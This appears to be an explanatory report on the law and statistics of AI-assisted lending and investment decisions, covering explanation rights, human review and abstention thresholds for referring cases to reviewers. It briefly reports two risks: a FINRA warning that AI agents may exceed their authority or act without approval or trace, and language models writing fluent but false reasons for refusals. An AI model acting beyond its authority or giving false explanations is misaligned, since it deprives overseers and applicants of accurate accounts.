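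In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. The complexity of the system does not remove the duty to explain. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with €200 less in monthly commitments.

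The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet with a generative system. A language model can write fluent reasons for a refusal, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the system reached its recommendation. A lender that sends them to the applicant may be giving her a clear but false explanation. It is safer for the lender to use a score or rule that it can inspect to produce the recommendation, and to use the language model only to draft the letter.

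Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a firm claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the applicant's interest against the firm's. This ruling was incompatible with an Austrian provision that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Software vendors often make the same claim to the lenders who buy from them, so a lender should know before signing a contract whether it could get the information if a court asked for it.

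### Human intervention in consumer credit

The EU's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies to more systems than Article 22 does, because it covers any assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the decision. It covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, including "buy now, pay later" credit, but not mortgages. It applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws, such as the Irish regulations that Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) describes. But the Dutch act was still in its final stages in late October, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026).

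Article 18 of the directive, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), gives the borrower a right to human intervention. Under this right, she can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give the lender her own view, and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay and, if the assessment was automated, say so and explain how to contest the decision.

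These rights depend on someone asking. A borrower who gets a loan because the system overlooked a bad year has no reason to complain, at least until she can't repay it. Article 18 covers this case by requiring the lender to verify its information appropriately, using independent documents where necessary, and to lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. An abstention doesn't indicate this, so the lender can't treat it as permission to lend. The lender can ask for more evidence, give the case to a person or refuse the loan.

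Article 18 also bars a lender from cancelling a loan or worsening its terms because it finds, after signing, that it conducted the assessment incorrectly. The exception is when the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. A lender that goes ahead without a missing document therefore can't later cancel the loan because of its own omission.

The directive leaves gaps in data protection, so Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs the GDPR and the EU's AI Act to complement it.

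### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Under Article 14, the developer must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, the lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

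Article 26 assigns the reviewer's role to named people more firmly than most supervisory guidance does. Its condition about data also supports abstention, since a lender that gives the system two tax returns when it needs three would struggle to call the input sufficient. But neither article requires the system to withhold a conclusion, and the duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only after their design changes significantly.

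The act has an exception for systems that perform only a preparatory task, but it doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and a credit score is a profile. A lender therefore can't use the exception by arguing that its credit-scoring system only recommends. A tool that only copied figures from a sole trader's tax returns into a table might still qualify. If it also judged how reliable the trader's income was, it would be hard to argue that it wasn't profiling.

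### Reasons for refusal in US lending

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for an adverse action. In many cases the lender may instead tell the applicant that she can request the reasons. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant.

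This duty can expose errors in the loan memo that lead to a refusal, but not those that lead to an approval. Suppose the system wrongly reports that revenue fell, and the officer refuses the loan for that reason. A letter that cites falling revenue gives the officer's actual reason, although it is false, and the owner can see the mistake and send the missing return. If the system wrongly reports that revenue grew steadily and the officer approves the loan, Regulation B requires no reasons, and probably nobody outside the bank learns of the error.

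The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on credit refusals made with AI. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows.

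The withdrawal left lenders' duty in place, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which stayed in force. The bureau withdrew 67 documents at once and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The NCLC, a consumer law centre, notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. Lenders can no longer cite the circulars as current policy, but the withdrawal does not strengthen the defence that a model is too complicated to explain.

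The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026 through a final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The rule deals with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but not the notice of reasons. Disparate impact means harm that falls more heavily on one group without any intention to discriminate, and the bureau removed it from the regulation effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree with the bureau's interpretation.

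A gate that requires three years of tax returns will delay young businesses more often than old ones. If one ethnic group owns more of the young businesses, the gate will delay that group more. Under the amended regulation, this difference alone is no longer a violation, so a lender has less legal reason to measure it.

### What happens when the model abstains

Regulation B treats an application according to whether it is complete, and has no category for one on which a model abstained. NAFCU, a credit union association, explains on its compliance blog that an application is complete when the lender has all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type and amount of credit. The lender must make a diligent effort to obtain what is missing. The model's confidence is irrelevant, so the same abstention can have different legal consequences depending on what is in the file.

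| Why the system abstained | What the lender can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A tax return is missing, and the other two aren't enough for a decision | Refuse because the application is incomplete, or send a notice of incompleteness | Leave the file in a queue past the deadline |
| A tax return is missing, but the other two are enough for a decision | Have a person decide, or send the notice | Refuse and give incompleteness as the reason |
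| The file is complete, but the business is unlike any that the model has seen | Have a person decide | Extend the deadline, or give the abstention as the reason for a refusal |

In the second row, a false abstention becomes a legal problem. If the two returns would have supported a decision and the lender refuses the loan as "incomplete", it has given a reason the regulation doesn't allow. Someone therefore needs to check whether the abstention was correct before the lender sends the letter.

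A lender must notify consumers, and businesses with revenue of up to $1 million, of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must notify larger businesses within a reasonable time, as the CFPB explains. If an application is incomplete, the lender also has 30 days to either act on it or send a written notice that names the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline for providing it and warns that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application.

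Suppose a business with $900,000 in revenue applies on 1 March without the middle year's tax return, and the system abstains two days later. The lender has until 31 March to act on the application or send the notice. It sends the notice on 10 March, asking for the return by the end of the month. If the return arrives on 25 March and completes the file, the lender has until 24 April to approve the loan, refuse it or make a counteroffer, even if the system abstains again.

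If the return never arrives, the lender has no further obligations. It can treat the application as withdrawn without sending a refusal, according to Compliance Cohort's *ECOA Incomplete Application Notice*, a guide for compliance staff. This is fair when the applicant has lost interest, but it also lets a lender close many applications without stating a reason for any of them. A badly designed gate that demands unnecessary documents would therefore barely show up in the lender's refusal figures.

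If a lender forgets an application it has put on hold, it breaches its duty to notify the applicant, but no rule in Regulation B turns its silence into a refusal on the thirty-first day. If the staff have stopped considering the application, however, they have refused it in substance, and the applicant should get a notice and reasons. The practical test is whether anyone is still working on the file or waiting for something they have asked for. A lender can't apply that test unless the system records when it abstained, why, and who received the case.

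### Investment advice and trading

Investment managers owe their legal duties mainly to the client whose money is at stake. A company has no right to know why a fund declined to buy its shares, so investment law has no equivalent of the lender's refusal letter.

Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty in their interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in 2019 that the duty of care includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The equity memo seems to fail this test, because an analyst could have found the company's newer filing in minutes. The duty belongs to the adviser even though an AI system drafted the memo, and a client can't waive it entirely.

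The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, with written procedures and a registered principal responsible for each type of business. In 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI tools, whether firms build or buy them. Its 2026 oversight report warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or act in ways that nobody can trace. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to log what agents do and how to restrict their behaviour. A firm that ignored all of these suggestions would find it harder to show that its supervision is reasonable.

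FINRA also requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an equity trading algorithm to register as securities traders. This requirement is unusual because financial law tends to regulate the person who uses a model and leave oversight of the developer to the firm. It gives the regulator someone to question when the real decision was made in the design, as it often is with a system that trades unattended.

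The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, comes closest to a legally required gate. A broker that trades directly on an exchange, or lets customers trade through its connection, must have controls that check orders before they reach the market. The controls must block duplicate orders, orders with obviously wrong prices or sizes, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or fail pre-entry regulatory requirements. The broker must have direct and exclusive authority over the controls, with a narrow exception for some duties that it can allocate to another registered broker. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

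A customer's trading agent therefore can't be the only check on its own orders. The rule is stricter than a human signature in one respect, because the system blocks an order that fails its checks even if no one is paying attention. But the rule protects the market and the broker from reckless orders and doesn't protect the client from bad research. An order for 5,000 shares at the current price, based on the outdated report, would pass every check.

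### When a vendor supplies the model

Lenders and brokers rarely transfer their legal duties to the vendor when they buy a model. A US lender must give the specific reasons for refusing an applicant even if a vendor calculated the score, and a broker must supervise a tool it buys as it would one it built. A broker may use outside software for its market access controls, but it must keep those controls under its direct and exclusive control.

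European law sometimes makes a second party responsible without releasing the first. After SCHUFA, an agency whose score determines the outcome must comply with Article 22, and the bank still has its own duties to the borrower under the Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act divides duties between the provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. A lender that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties as well.

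Contracts can settle who pays for a mistake. A vendor might promise to compensate the lender if the system misdescribes a borrower, which is useful if the vendor can afford to pay. Applicants and regulators can still hold the lender to its own duties. A contractual right to obtain the reasons for an output within a few days is probably more useful, since a US lender may have only 30 days to decide and notify the applicant.

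### What counts as a human decision

These laws are fairly clear about which firm is answerable, but much less clear about how much a person must do before the decision counts as hers. The AI Act requires the reviewer to have competence, training and authority, but sets no minimum time for each case. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles the borrower to a review, but doesn't specify what the reviewer must read. Regulation B doesn't require a human decision, so a fully automated refusal can comply if the lender's stated reasons are specific and true.

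Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. One factor in deciding whether involvement was meaningful is how far profiling led to the result. Ministers can make regulations on which cases count. Without them, a lender has to judge for itself whether an analyst who spends four minutes on a memo is meaningfully involved.

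The CJEU's approach helps somewhat because it depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. But frequent agreement with the model is as ambiguous as a low rate of returned memos. A rule that counted only disagreements would penalise a lender for having an accurate model and might encourage pointless overrides.

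## The theory of withholding and delegating a decision

The law sometimes requires human involvement in a credit decision but gives lenders little guidance on which cases a person should review. Statisticians have studied that choice since the 1950s. They treat abstention as an action with its own cost, which a lender can compare with the cost of approving or refusing.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule for withholding a decision comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957) studied how a machine should recognise characters from a noisy signal when it could reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and sought the design with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the subject in 1970, the same year that Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, stated the same rule with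 a threshold that depends on the relative weights of an error and a rejection.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most likely answer has probability m of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − m, the probability that it is wrong. Abstaining always has a loss of c. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − m is greater than c. Applying this rule to each case separately also gives the lowest expected total loss, since the answer in one case doesn't affect the loss in another.

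When there are two possible answers, the system abstains if the probability of "yes" falls between two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where c is the cost of abstaining as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. The system then answers "yes" above 80%, "no" below 20%, and abstains in between. It answers "yes" whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so a scoring model has to be accurate near the thresholds but can be fairly rough elsewhere. If c is 0.5 or more, there is no reason to abstain, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

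A lender's mistakes don't all cost the same, so it needs the more general version in Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For a case x, the expected cost of the best available answer is:

r(x) = the minimum, over possible answers a, of Σ P(y | x) × cost(y, a)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y. The system abstains when r(x) exceeds the cost of abstaining.

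Chow assumed that the designer knew the statistics of the noise, but a lender has only estimates of default probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A lender could, for example, require more certainty to predict repayment than to predict default.

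### When a loan is worth referring

In a hypothetical example, a lender gains $8 per $100 lent if the borrower repays and loses $60 if the borrower defaults. A review costs $1 per $100 lent, and p is the probability of default. The table compares the lender's options, including review by either of two reviewers who differ in skill.

| Action | Expected gain per $100 lent |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
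| Approve without review | 8(1 − p) − 60p = 8 − 68p |
| Refer to a perfect reviewer | 8(1 − p) − 1 = 7 − 8p |
| Refer to a reviewer who stops 60% of bad loans and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones | 0.9 × 8(1 − p) − 0.4 × 60p − 1 = 6.2 − 31.2p |

Without review, approving beats refusing when 8 − 68p is above zero, so the lender should approve when p is below 8/68, or 11.8%.

Referring a loan to the perfect reviewer beats approving it when 7 − 8p > 8 − 68p, which means p is above about 1.7%. Referring beats refusing when 7 − 8p > 0, which means p is below 87.5%. The lender should therefore approve only the safest loans, refuse only the riskiest, and refer the rest to her.

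For the imperfect reviewer, the first comparison is 6.2 − 31.2p > 8 − 68p, or 36.8p > 1.8, so p has to be above 4.9%. The second is 6.2 − 31.2p > 0, so p has to be below 19.9%. The model, the loans and the price of a review haven't changed, but the range of p in which referral is worthwhile has shrunk from about 86 percentage points to 15. The lender therefore can't set the gate properly without knowing how good its reviewers are.

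On a $250,000 loan with a 3% default probability, approving immediately is worth $14,900 on average. Referring the loan to the imperfect reviewer is worth $13,160, or $1,740 less, because her fee and the good borrowers she turns away cost the lender more than it saves when she catches bad loans.

If a reviewer is not accurate enough, no case is worth referring to her. Referral is most valuable at p = 11.8%, where approving and refusing are both worth nothing. If she stops a share s of bad loans and wrongly refuses a share w of good ones, referral at that point is worth 7.06(s − w) − 1, so s must exceed w by more than about 14 percentage points. A reviewer who stops 30% of bad loans and wrongly refuses 20% of good ones does not meet this threshold.

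Chow's rule with a fixed abstention cost of $1 gives exactly the perfect reviewer's band. Approving has an expected cost of 60p, refusing has an expected cost of 8(1 − p) in lost profit, and the lender abstains when the smaller of these is more than $1. With the imperfect reviewer, the cost of abstaining also includes her mistakes, so it is 1 + 0.8(1 − p) + 24p and rises with the risk of the loan. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a form of the rule in which this cost varies from case to case. Lenders also need it to vary with loan size, because a review with a fixed cost of $2,500 costs $10 per $100 on a $25,000 loan, which is more than the lender could gain from the loan.

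#### Missing evidence and the value of waiting

A default probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An estimate may be 8% because a complete file shows that the business is somewhat risky, or because a tax return is missing and nobody knows how the business did that year. Waiting for more evidence can help in the second case, but probably not in the first.

Suppose the lender can obtain the missing return for $1 per $100 lent. The return has an 80% chance of showing an ordinary year, which would lower the default probability to 4%, and a 20% chance of showing a near-collapse, which would raise it to 24%. The lender would approve the loan in the first case and refuse it in the second. Its expected gain from waiting for the return is $3.22 per $100 after the $1 cost, compared with $2.56 from approving now, so it should wait.

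If the return could only move the probability to 7% or 9%, the lender would approve either way and would have paid for nothing. Abstaining would then be a false abstention. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which documents could plausibly change the decision.

### Coverage and selective risk

Many lenders would struggle to put a price on abstention but could say how many errors they will tolerate. Let g(x) = 1 when the gate releases the conclusion on case x, and g(x) = 0 when the system abstains. Then:

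Coverage = E[g(x)]

Selective risk = E[cost of error × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E means the average over all cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate among released conclusions.

If 50 of 1,000 draft memos contain a serious error, and the gate releases 800 memos, including 16 bad ones, then coverage is 80% and the error rate falls from 5% to a selective risk of 2%. The gate also withholds 34 bad memos and 166 good ones.

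Those 200 memos still need a decision, but selective risk excludes them. If the imperfect reviewer from the loan example handles them with the same skill, she passes about 14 of the 34 bad memos and rejects about 17 of the 166 good ones. The whole process then passes about 30 bad memos, rather than the 16 counted in selective risk. A vendor that quotes only selective risk leaves out the part of the process that depends on the lender's staff.

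Lowering coverage reduces selective risk only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right. If it were equally confident in good and bad memos, releasing only the most confident half would leave the error rate at 5%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two measures of confidence for the same type of image classifier by plotting the error rate at each level of coverage. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, a large image collection, the error rate was 10% when confidence was measured by the model's highest output score and more than 20% with the other measure. A gate can use such scores even though many people distrust them as probabilities, because the scores only have to rank the cases correctly.

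A firm can set the threshold in three ways. It can assign a cost to each abstention, as in the loan example. It can set a maximum selective risk and release as many conclusions as that allows. Or it can set a minimum coverage, perhaps because its analysts can handle only 200 memos a week, and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by the expected loss from the model's answer and release those below a cutoff. The choice therefore depends mostly on which number the firm can defend. The proof doesn't account for differences between reviewers, so a firm that ranks cases only by the model's uncertainty may send them to someone who can't improve on the model's answer.

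*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies the same definitions to language models that judge scientific claims. In its tests, accuracy varied only modestly among six models, while withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially. The paper ranks false support as the worst error and assigns no penalty to abstention. That may be reasonable in a study of error control, but a lender that used Chow's rule with no penalty for abstaining would never decide a case, because every decision carries some chance of error. A zero penalty makes sense only alongside a minimum coverage requirement.

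### How to validate a threshold

A validator tests a gate on 300 cases in which it released a conclusion, and finds no errors. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is b, the chance of this result is (1 − b)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives b = 0.99%, so the validator can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. For a lender releasing 20,000 memos a year, the test therefore does not rule out nearly 200 bad ones. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

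Only released conclusions count towards the 300, so if the gate releases 60% of cases, the validator needs about 500 cases. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 released cases with no errors.

The bound also assumes that she chose the threshold before looking at the results. If she tries ten thresholds on the same data and picks the best, its result may be partly luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong by ten, which raises the bound for 300 clean cases to about 1.75%. Geifman and El-Yaniv built this correction into an automatic search for the threshold. With about 5,000 test images and a target error rate of 1%, their method covered 78.6% of a separate set of images and erred on 0.92% of those.

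Their guarantee requires the test cases and the later cases to be independent draws from the same population. If the validator used only complete loan files, she can learn very little from 300 clean results about files with a missing year. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) applies the method to trading, where the assumption is harder to defend because market conditions change and profitable patterns attract competitors. A firm with several gates also has to test them together, since each gate receives only the cases that earlier ones released.

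The validator must also know which conclusions were wrong. An analyst can check a memo against the borrower's tax returns in an afternoon, but a loan may take years to default. Even then, one default doesn't prove that an estimated 5% chance of default was wrong, because that estimate implies that about 5 in 100 such borrowers will default.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version that works with any model.

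Suppose a model forecasts borrowers' earnings for next year. The lender takes 99 past borrowers whose data were not used to build the model, works out how far off each forecast was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% rate, it takes the 90th smallest error, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is $40,000 and the forecast for a new applicant is $130,000, the range is $90,000 to $170,000. If the loan needs earnings of $75,000, the whole range is above that amount and the gate can release the conclusion that earnings will cover repayments. If the loan needs $100,000, the range extends both above and below that amount, so the system abstains.

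The guarantee holds because, if the new applicant resembles the past borrowers, the error in her forecast is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. The guarantee holds even if the model is very inaccurate, but its ranges will then be too wide to be useful.

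In the conformal prediction literature, "coverage" means the share of ranges that contain the true value. "Containment" is a clearer name, because "coverage" can also mean the share of cases in which a system gives a conclusion.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over applicants and over possible sets of past borrowers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often apply it to a particular prediction. A credit officer can't say that a particular applicant's earnings have a 90% chance of falling between $90,000 and $170,000. The applicant's business may belong to a type for which the ranges contain the actual earnings only half the time, while the ranges for other types are wider than necessary.

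The average also doesn't apply to the conclusions that a gate releases. For 1,000 applicants, the method might give each a set containing one answer ("will repay" or "will default") or both. At 90% containment, 100 of these sets leave out the true answer. If 400 sets contain both answers, they can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 sets with a single answer. A gate that releases only single answers then has a selective risk of 16.7%, not 10%. A lender could easily overlook this, because the method would have delivered the 90% containment it was set to.

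Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the population. Guarantees are possible for groups that the lender defines in advance, and these are probably the best practical compromise. They require enough past cases in each group, and such cases are hardest to find for the unusual businesses that a lender knows least about.

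#### When borrowers or markets change

In a recession, new applicants no longer resemble the 99 past borrowers, so the ranking argument fails. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested eight supply-chain prediction tasks with a 90% containment target, using data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Containment fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 points in another, although both covered the same months.

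Standard tests for changes in the data detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the damage. One of these tests is an index that credit scorers routinely use to monitor applicants. When the index moves, a lender therefore knows that something has changed, but not whether its ranges still work. Lee found that failures tended to be worse when a model relied heavily on one input, but one task lost almost nothing even though a single input accounted for 43% of the total importance. Because this is a preprint about supply chains, it gives lenders a reason to check models that depend on one variable, but not a rule for accepting or rejecting them.

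*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for models that have become less reliable with age. Two of the researchers work at the US bank Capital One. They take a small set of recent cases with known outcomes and use half of it to train a second model, which predicts where the old model is likely to be wrong. They use the other half to set the ranges or sets of answers. The sets are wider where the old model has become unreliable, and the method needs less data than retraining a complicated model.

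The method suits fraud detection, where a bank often learns the outcome fairly soon. It is harder to use for business loans because it needs recent outcomes, and a lender may approve loans for a year or more before the first defaults show that borrowers have changed. During that time, it would be safer for the lender to lower coverage based on its credit staff's judgement than to wait for the statistics.

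### Learning to defer

A gate based on Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for abstaining, regardless of who receives the case. In "learning to defer", developers account for the reviewer's performance when they train the model and the gate. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) by including a human expert's decisions in the loss that the system minimises.

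The simplest system refers a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right about it, after allowing for the cost of her time. It may therefore keep a case on which the model is only 60% sure, if the expert is right on 55% of such cases, and refer one on which the model is 90% sure, if she is nearly always right on cases like it.

Suppose an analyst who knows restaurants well stops 80% of bad restaurant loans and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. With the costs in the loan example, the lender should send her restaurant loans with default probabilities between 2.9% and 33.7%. If she stops 30% of bad loans to software companies and wrongly refuses 20% of good ones, the lender should send her no software loans, but a single uncertainty threshold would send her both kinds.

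Training is difficult because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, so a computer cannot easily improve a model in small steps. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) devised a "consistent" surrogate loss in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, which means that with enough data, minimising it also leads to the best rule under the original objective. Their method learns a classifier and a rejector (the gate) from samples of the expert's decisions.

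This guarantee has limits even in theory. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several well-known surrogates lack realizable consistency, which means that minimising them may not find a perfect solution even when the available models include one. Researchers have also extended the approach to several experts, which suits a bank where one team handles property and another handles farms.

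The practical weakness is that the method assumes the expert will perform after deployment as she did in the training data. Once the system is running, she gets mostly hard cases, may see the model's draft first, and may have three times as many files to review. Her skill could easily fall, and the gate would keep sending her cases based on her earlier performance. A lender would need to measure her performance again under the new workload, since experiments on human reviewers provide only a rough starting point.

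### The outcomes that lenders never see

To use any of these methods, a lender needs to know how often reviewers turn away good borrowers. It normally can't know this, because a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay.

Suppose the model correctly gives 100 referred applicants a default probability of 10%. The imperfect reviewer stops six of the ten bad loans and refuses nine of the 90 good ones, so she approves 85, and four of them default. Suppose instead that the model is too pessimistic and the true probability is 4.7%. A reviewer who refused 15 applicants at random would also approve 85 and see about four default, so the lender could not tell from its records whether its reviewer was useful.

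The same gap affects the model, since developers normally train it on borrowers whom the lender accepted. If the lender always refused young restaurants, its data contains no reliable evidence about them, but the model may still give them a confident score. A validator who tests the threshold on past loans can't check those scores, because the past loans don't include young restaurants either.

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. One hundred loans of $5,000 each to applicants with a 20% default probability would lose $28,000 on average under the costs above, but the lender could estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes. It could also look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although those who found credit elsewhere may be more creditworthy than the rest. Or it could assign similar files at random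 to strict and lenient officers and examine the extra loans that the lenient officers made, though this wouldn't help with applicants whom every officer refuses.

Share prices are public, so if a system abstains on a company, the investment firm can check a year later how the shares performed. The firm therefore has far less excuse than a lender for not measuring its false abstentions.

### Abstention and gaps between groups

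Abstention can lower a system's average error rate while making the system less accurate for some groups. Erik Jones and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets. As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy for some groups fell.

The numbers in the following table are hypothetical, but they show how this can happen.

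| | Errors before the gate | Errors among released cases |
|---|---|---|
| Established businesses | 40 of 800 (5%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Young businesses | 30 of 200 (15%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| All | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 31 of 850 (3.6%) |

The gate has nearly halved the overall error rate but raised the rate for young businesses. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about a group. It may have learned that a certain pattern of bank deposits signals trouble, which is true of established businesses, but the pattern is normal for young ones. Its mistakes about young businesses then pass the gate, and the decisions withheld for that group are disproportionately ones it had right.

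Jones and colleagues found that abstention tends to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups, so they first trained the model to be similarly accurate across groups, then added abstention. With models trained that way, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. This seems the best place to start because it removes the cause of the problem. But it requires knowing who belongs to which group, and US lenders are generally barred from collecting applicants' race or sex outside mortgages and certain other exceptions.

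Other researchers change the rule for when a model abstains. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) makes fairness, as well as uncertainty, a ground for abstaining. Zhou and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe conformal methods that can set a separate error bound for each group. But in lending, separate thresholds for groups defined by race or sex could themselves be unlawful discrimination. A rule that equalises error rates will also usually withhold more conclusions about the group for which the model is least accurate. Members of that group then wait longer for a decision, and their outcomes depend more on the reviewers, who may have biases of their own.

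### Formal and real authority

So far the reviewer has had a known level of skill, but in practice her skill depends partly on how often she looks at the evidence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right to decide but lacks information will often accept a better-informed subordinate's proposal, as long as she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority.

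Suppose a credit officer is well informed in one case in five and follows the model in the rest. She has formal authority over every loan, but the model's output determines the decision in four out of five. If she disagrees with the model in 10% of the cases she understands, she overrides it in 2% of all cases. An officer who studied every file and disagreed with the model in 2% of cases would have the same override rate but five times as much real authority.

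This changes which loans the lender should refer. If the first officer is always right when informed, and the lender still pays $1 per $100 for each referral, referring a loan to her is worthwhile only when p is between 8.3% and 37.5%. For an officer who is always informed, the range is 1.7% to 87.5%. The lender could get more value from the first officer by sending her fewer files and giving her time to read them.

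Aghion and Tirole also argued that handing over formal authority gives a subordinate more incentive to gather information. This doesn't apply to software, since giving a model authority over a loan doesn't make it search harder for a missing tax return. It might apply to the model's developers, if they answer for the results.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) represents the authority delegated to an AI as the weight its recommendation receives. The firm's final position is a weighted average of that recommendation and one from an independently validated process, and the weight changes as evidence about the AI's reliability accumulates. If the AI recommends putting 5% of a fund into a company, the other process recommends 1%, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund invests 2%. This method suits decisions about the size of a trade better than loan decisions, where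 the lender has to approve or refuse. Dixon also keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from its measured reliability, which is sensible because a model can report high confidence while relying on an outdated filing.

The AI's real weight in a decision may differ from the weight set in the policy. If the analysts behind the second recommendation read the AI's memo first and move halfway towards it, they recommend 3%, and the fund invests 3.5%. The AI's real weight is then 62.5%, although the policy sets it at 25%. In Dixon's simulations, the adaptive method scored best except when the AI was persistently poor, where a simpler method that kept close to the validated process did better. Dixon scored all the methods on the objective that the adaptive method is designed to maximise, so its lead is weaker evidence in its favour than it appears.

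### What a lender has to supply

Given the costs and probabilities, we can calculate where a gate should be and how high the error rate could still be after a test. Those inputs can't be derived from mathematics alone, and small changes in them can move the gate a long way. The table uses the imperfect reviewer from the loan example unless otherwise noted.

| Quantity | Where a lender could get it | Effect of a different value |
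|---|---|---|
| Loss on default | Records of past recoveries | At $40 instead of $60, the band for referral moves from 4.9–19.9% to 7.3–26.7% |
| Cost of a review, including delay | Staff time and the number of applicants who give up | At $3 instead of $1, the band shrinks to 10.3–13.5% |
| Default probability | A model tested on recent borrowers | If the model reports 3% when the truth is 6%, the lender skips a worthwhile review |
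| Reviewer's skill | Test files with known answers | At 30% of bad loans stopped and 20% of good ones refused, no referral is worthwhile |

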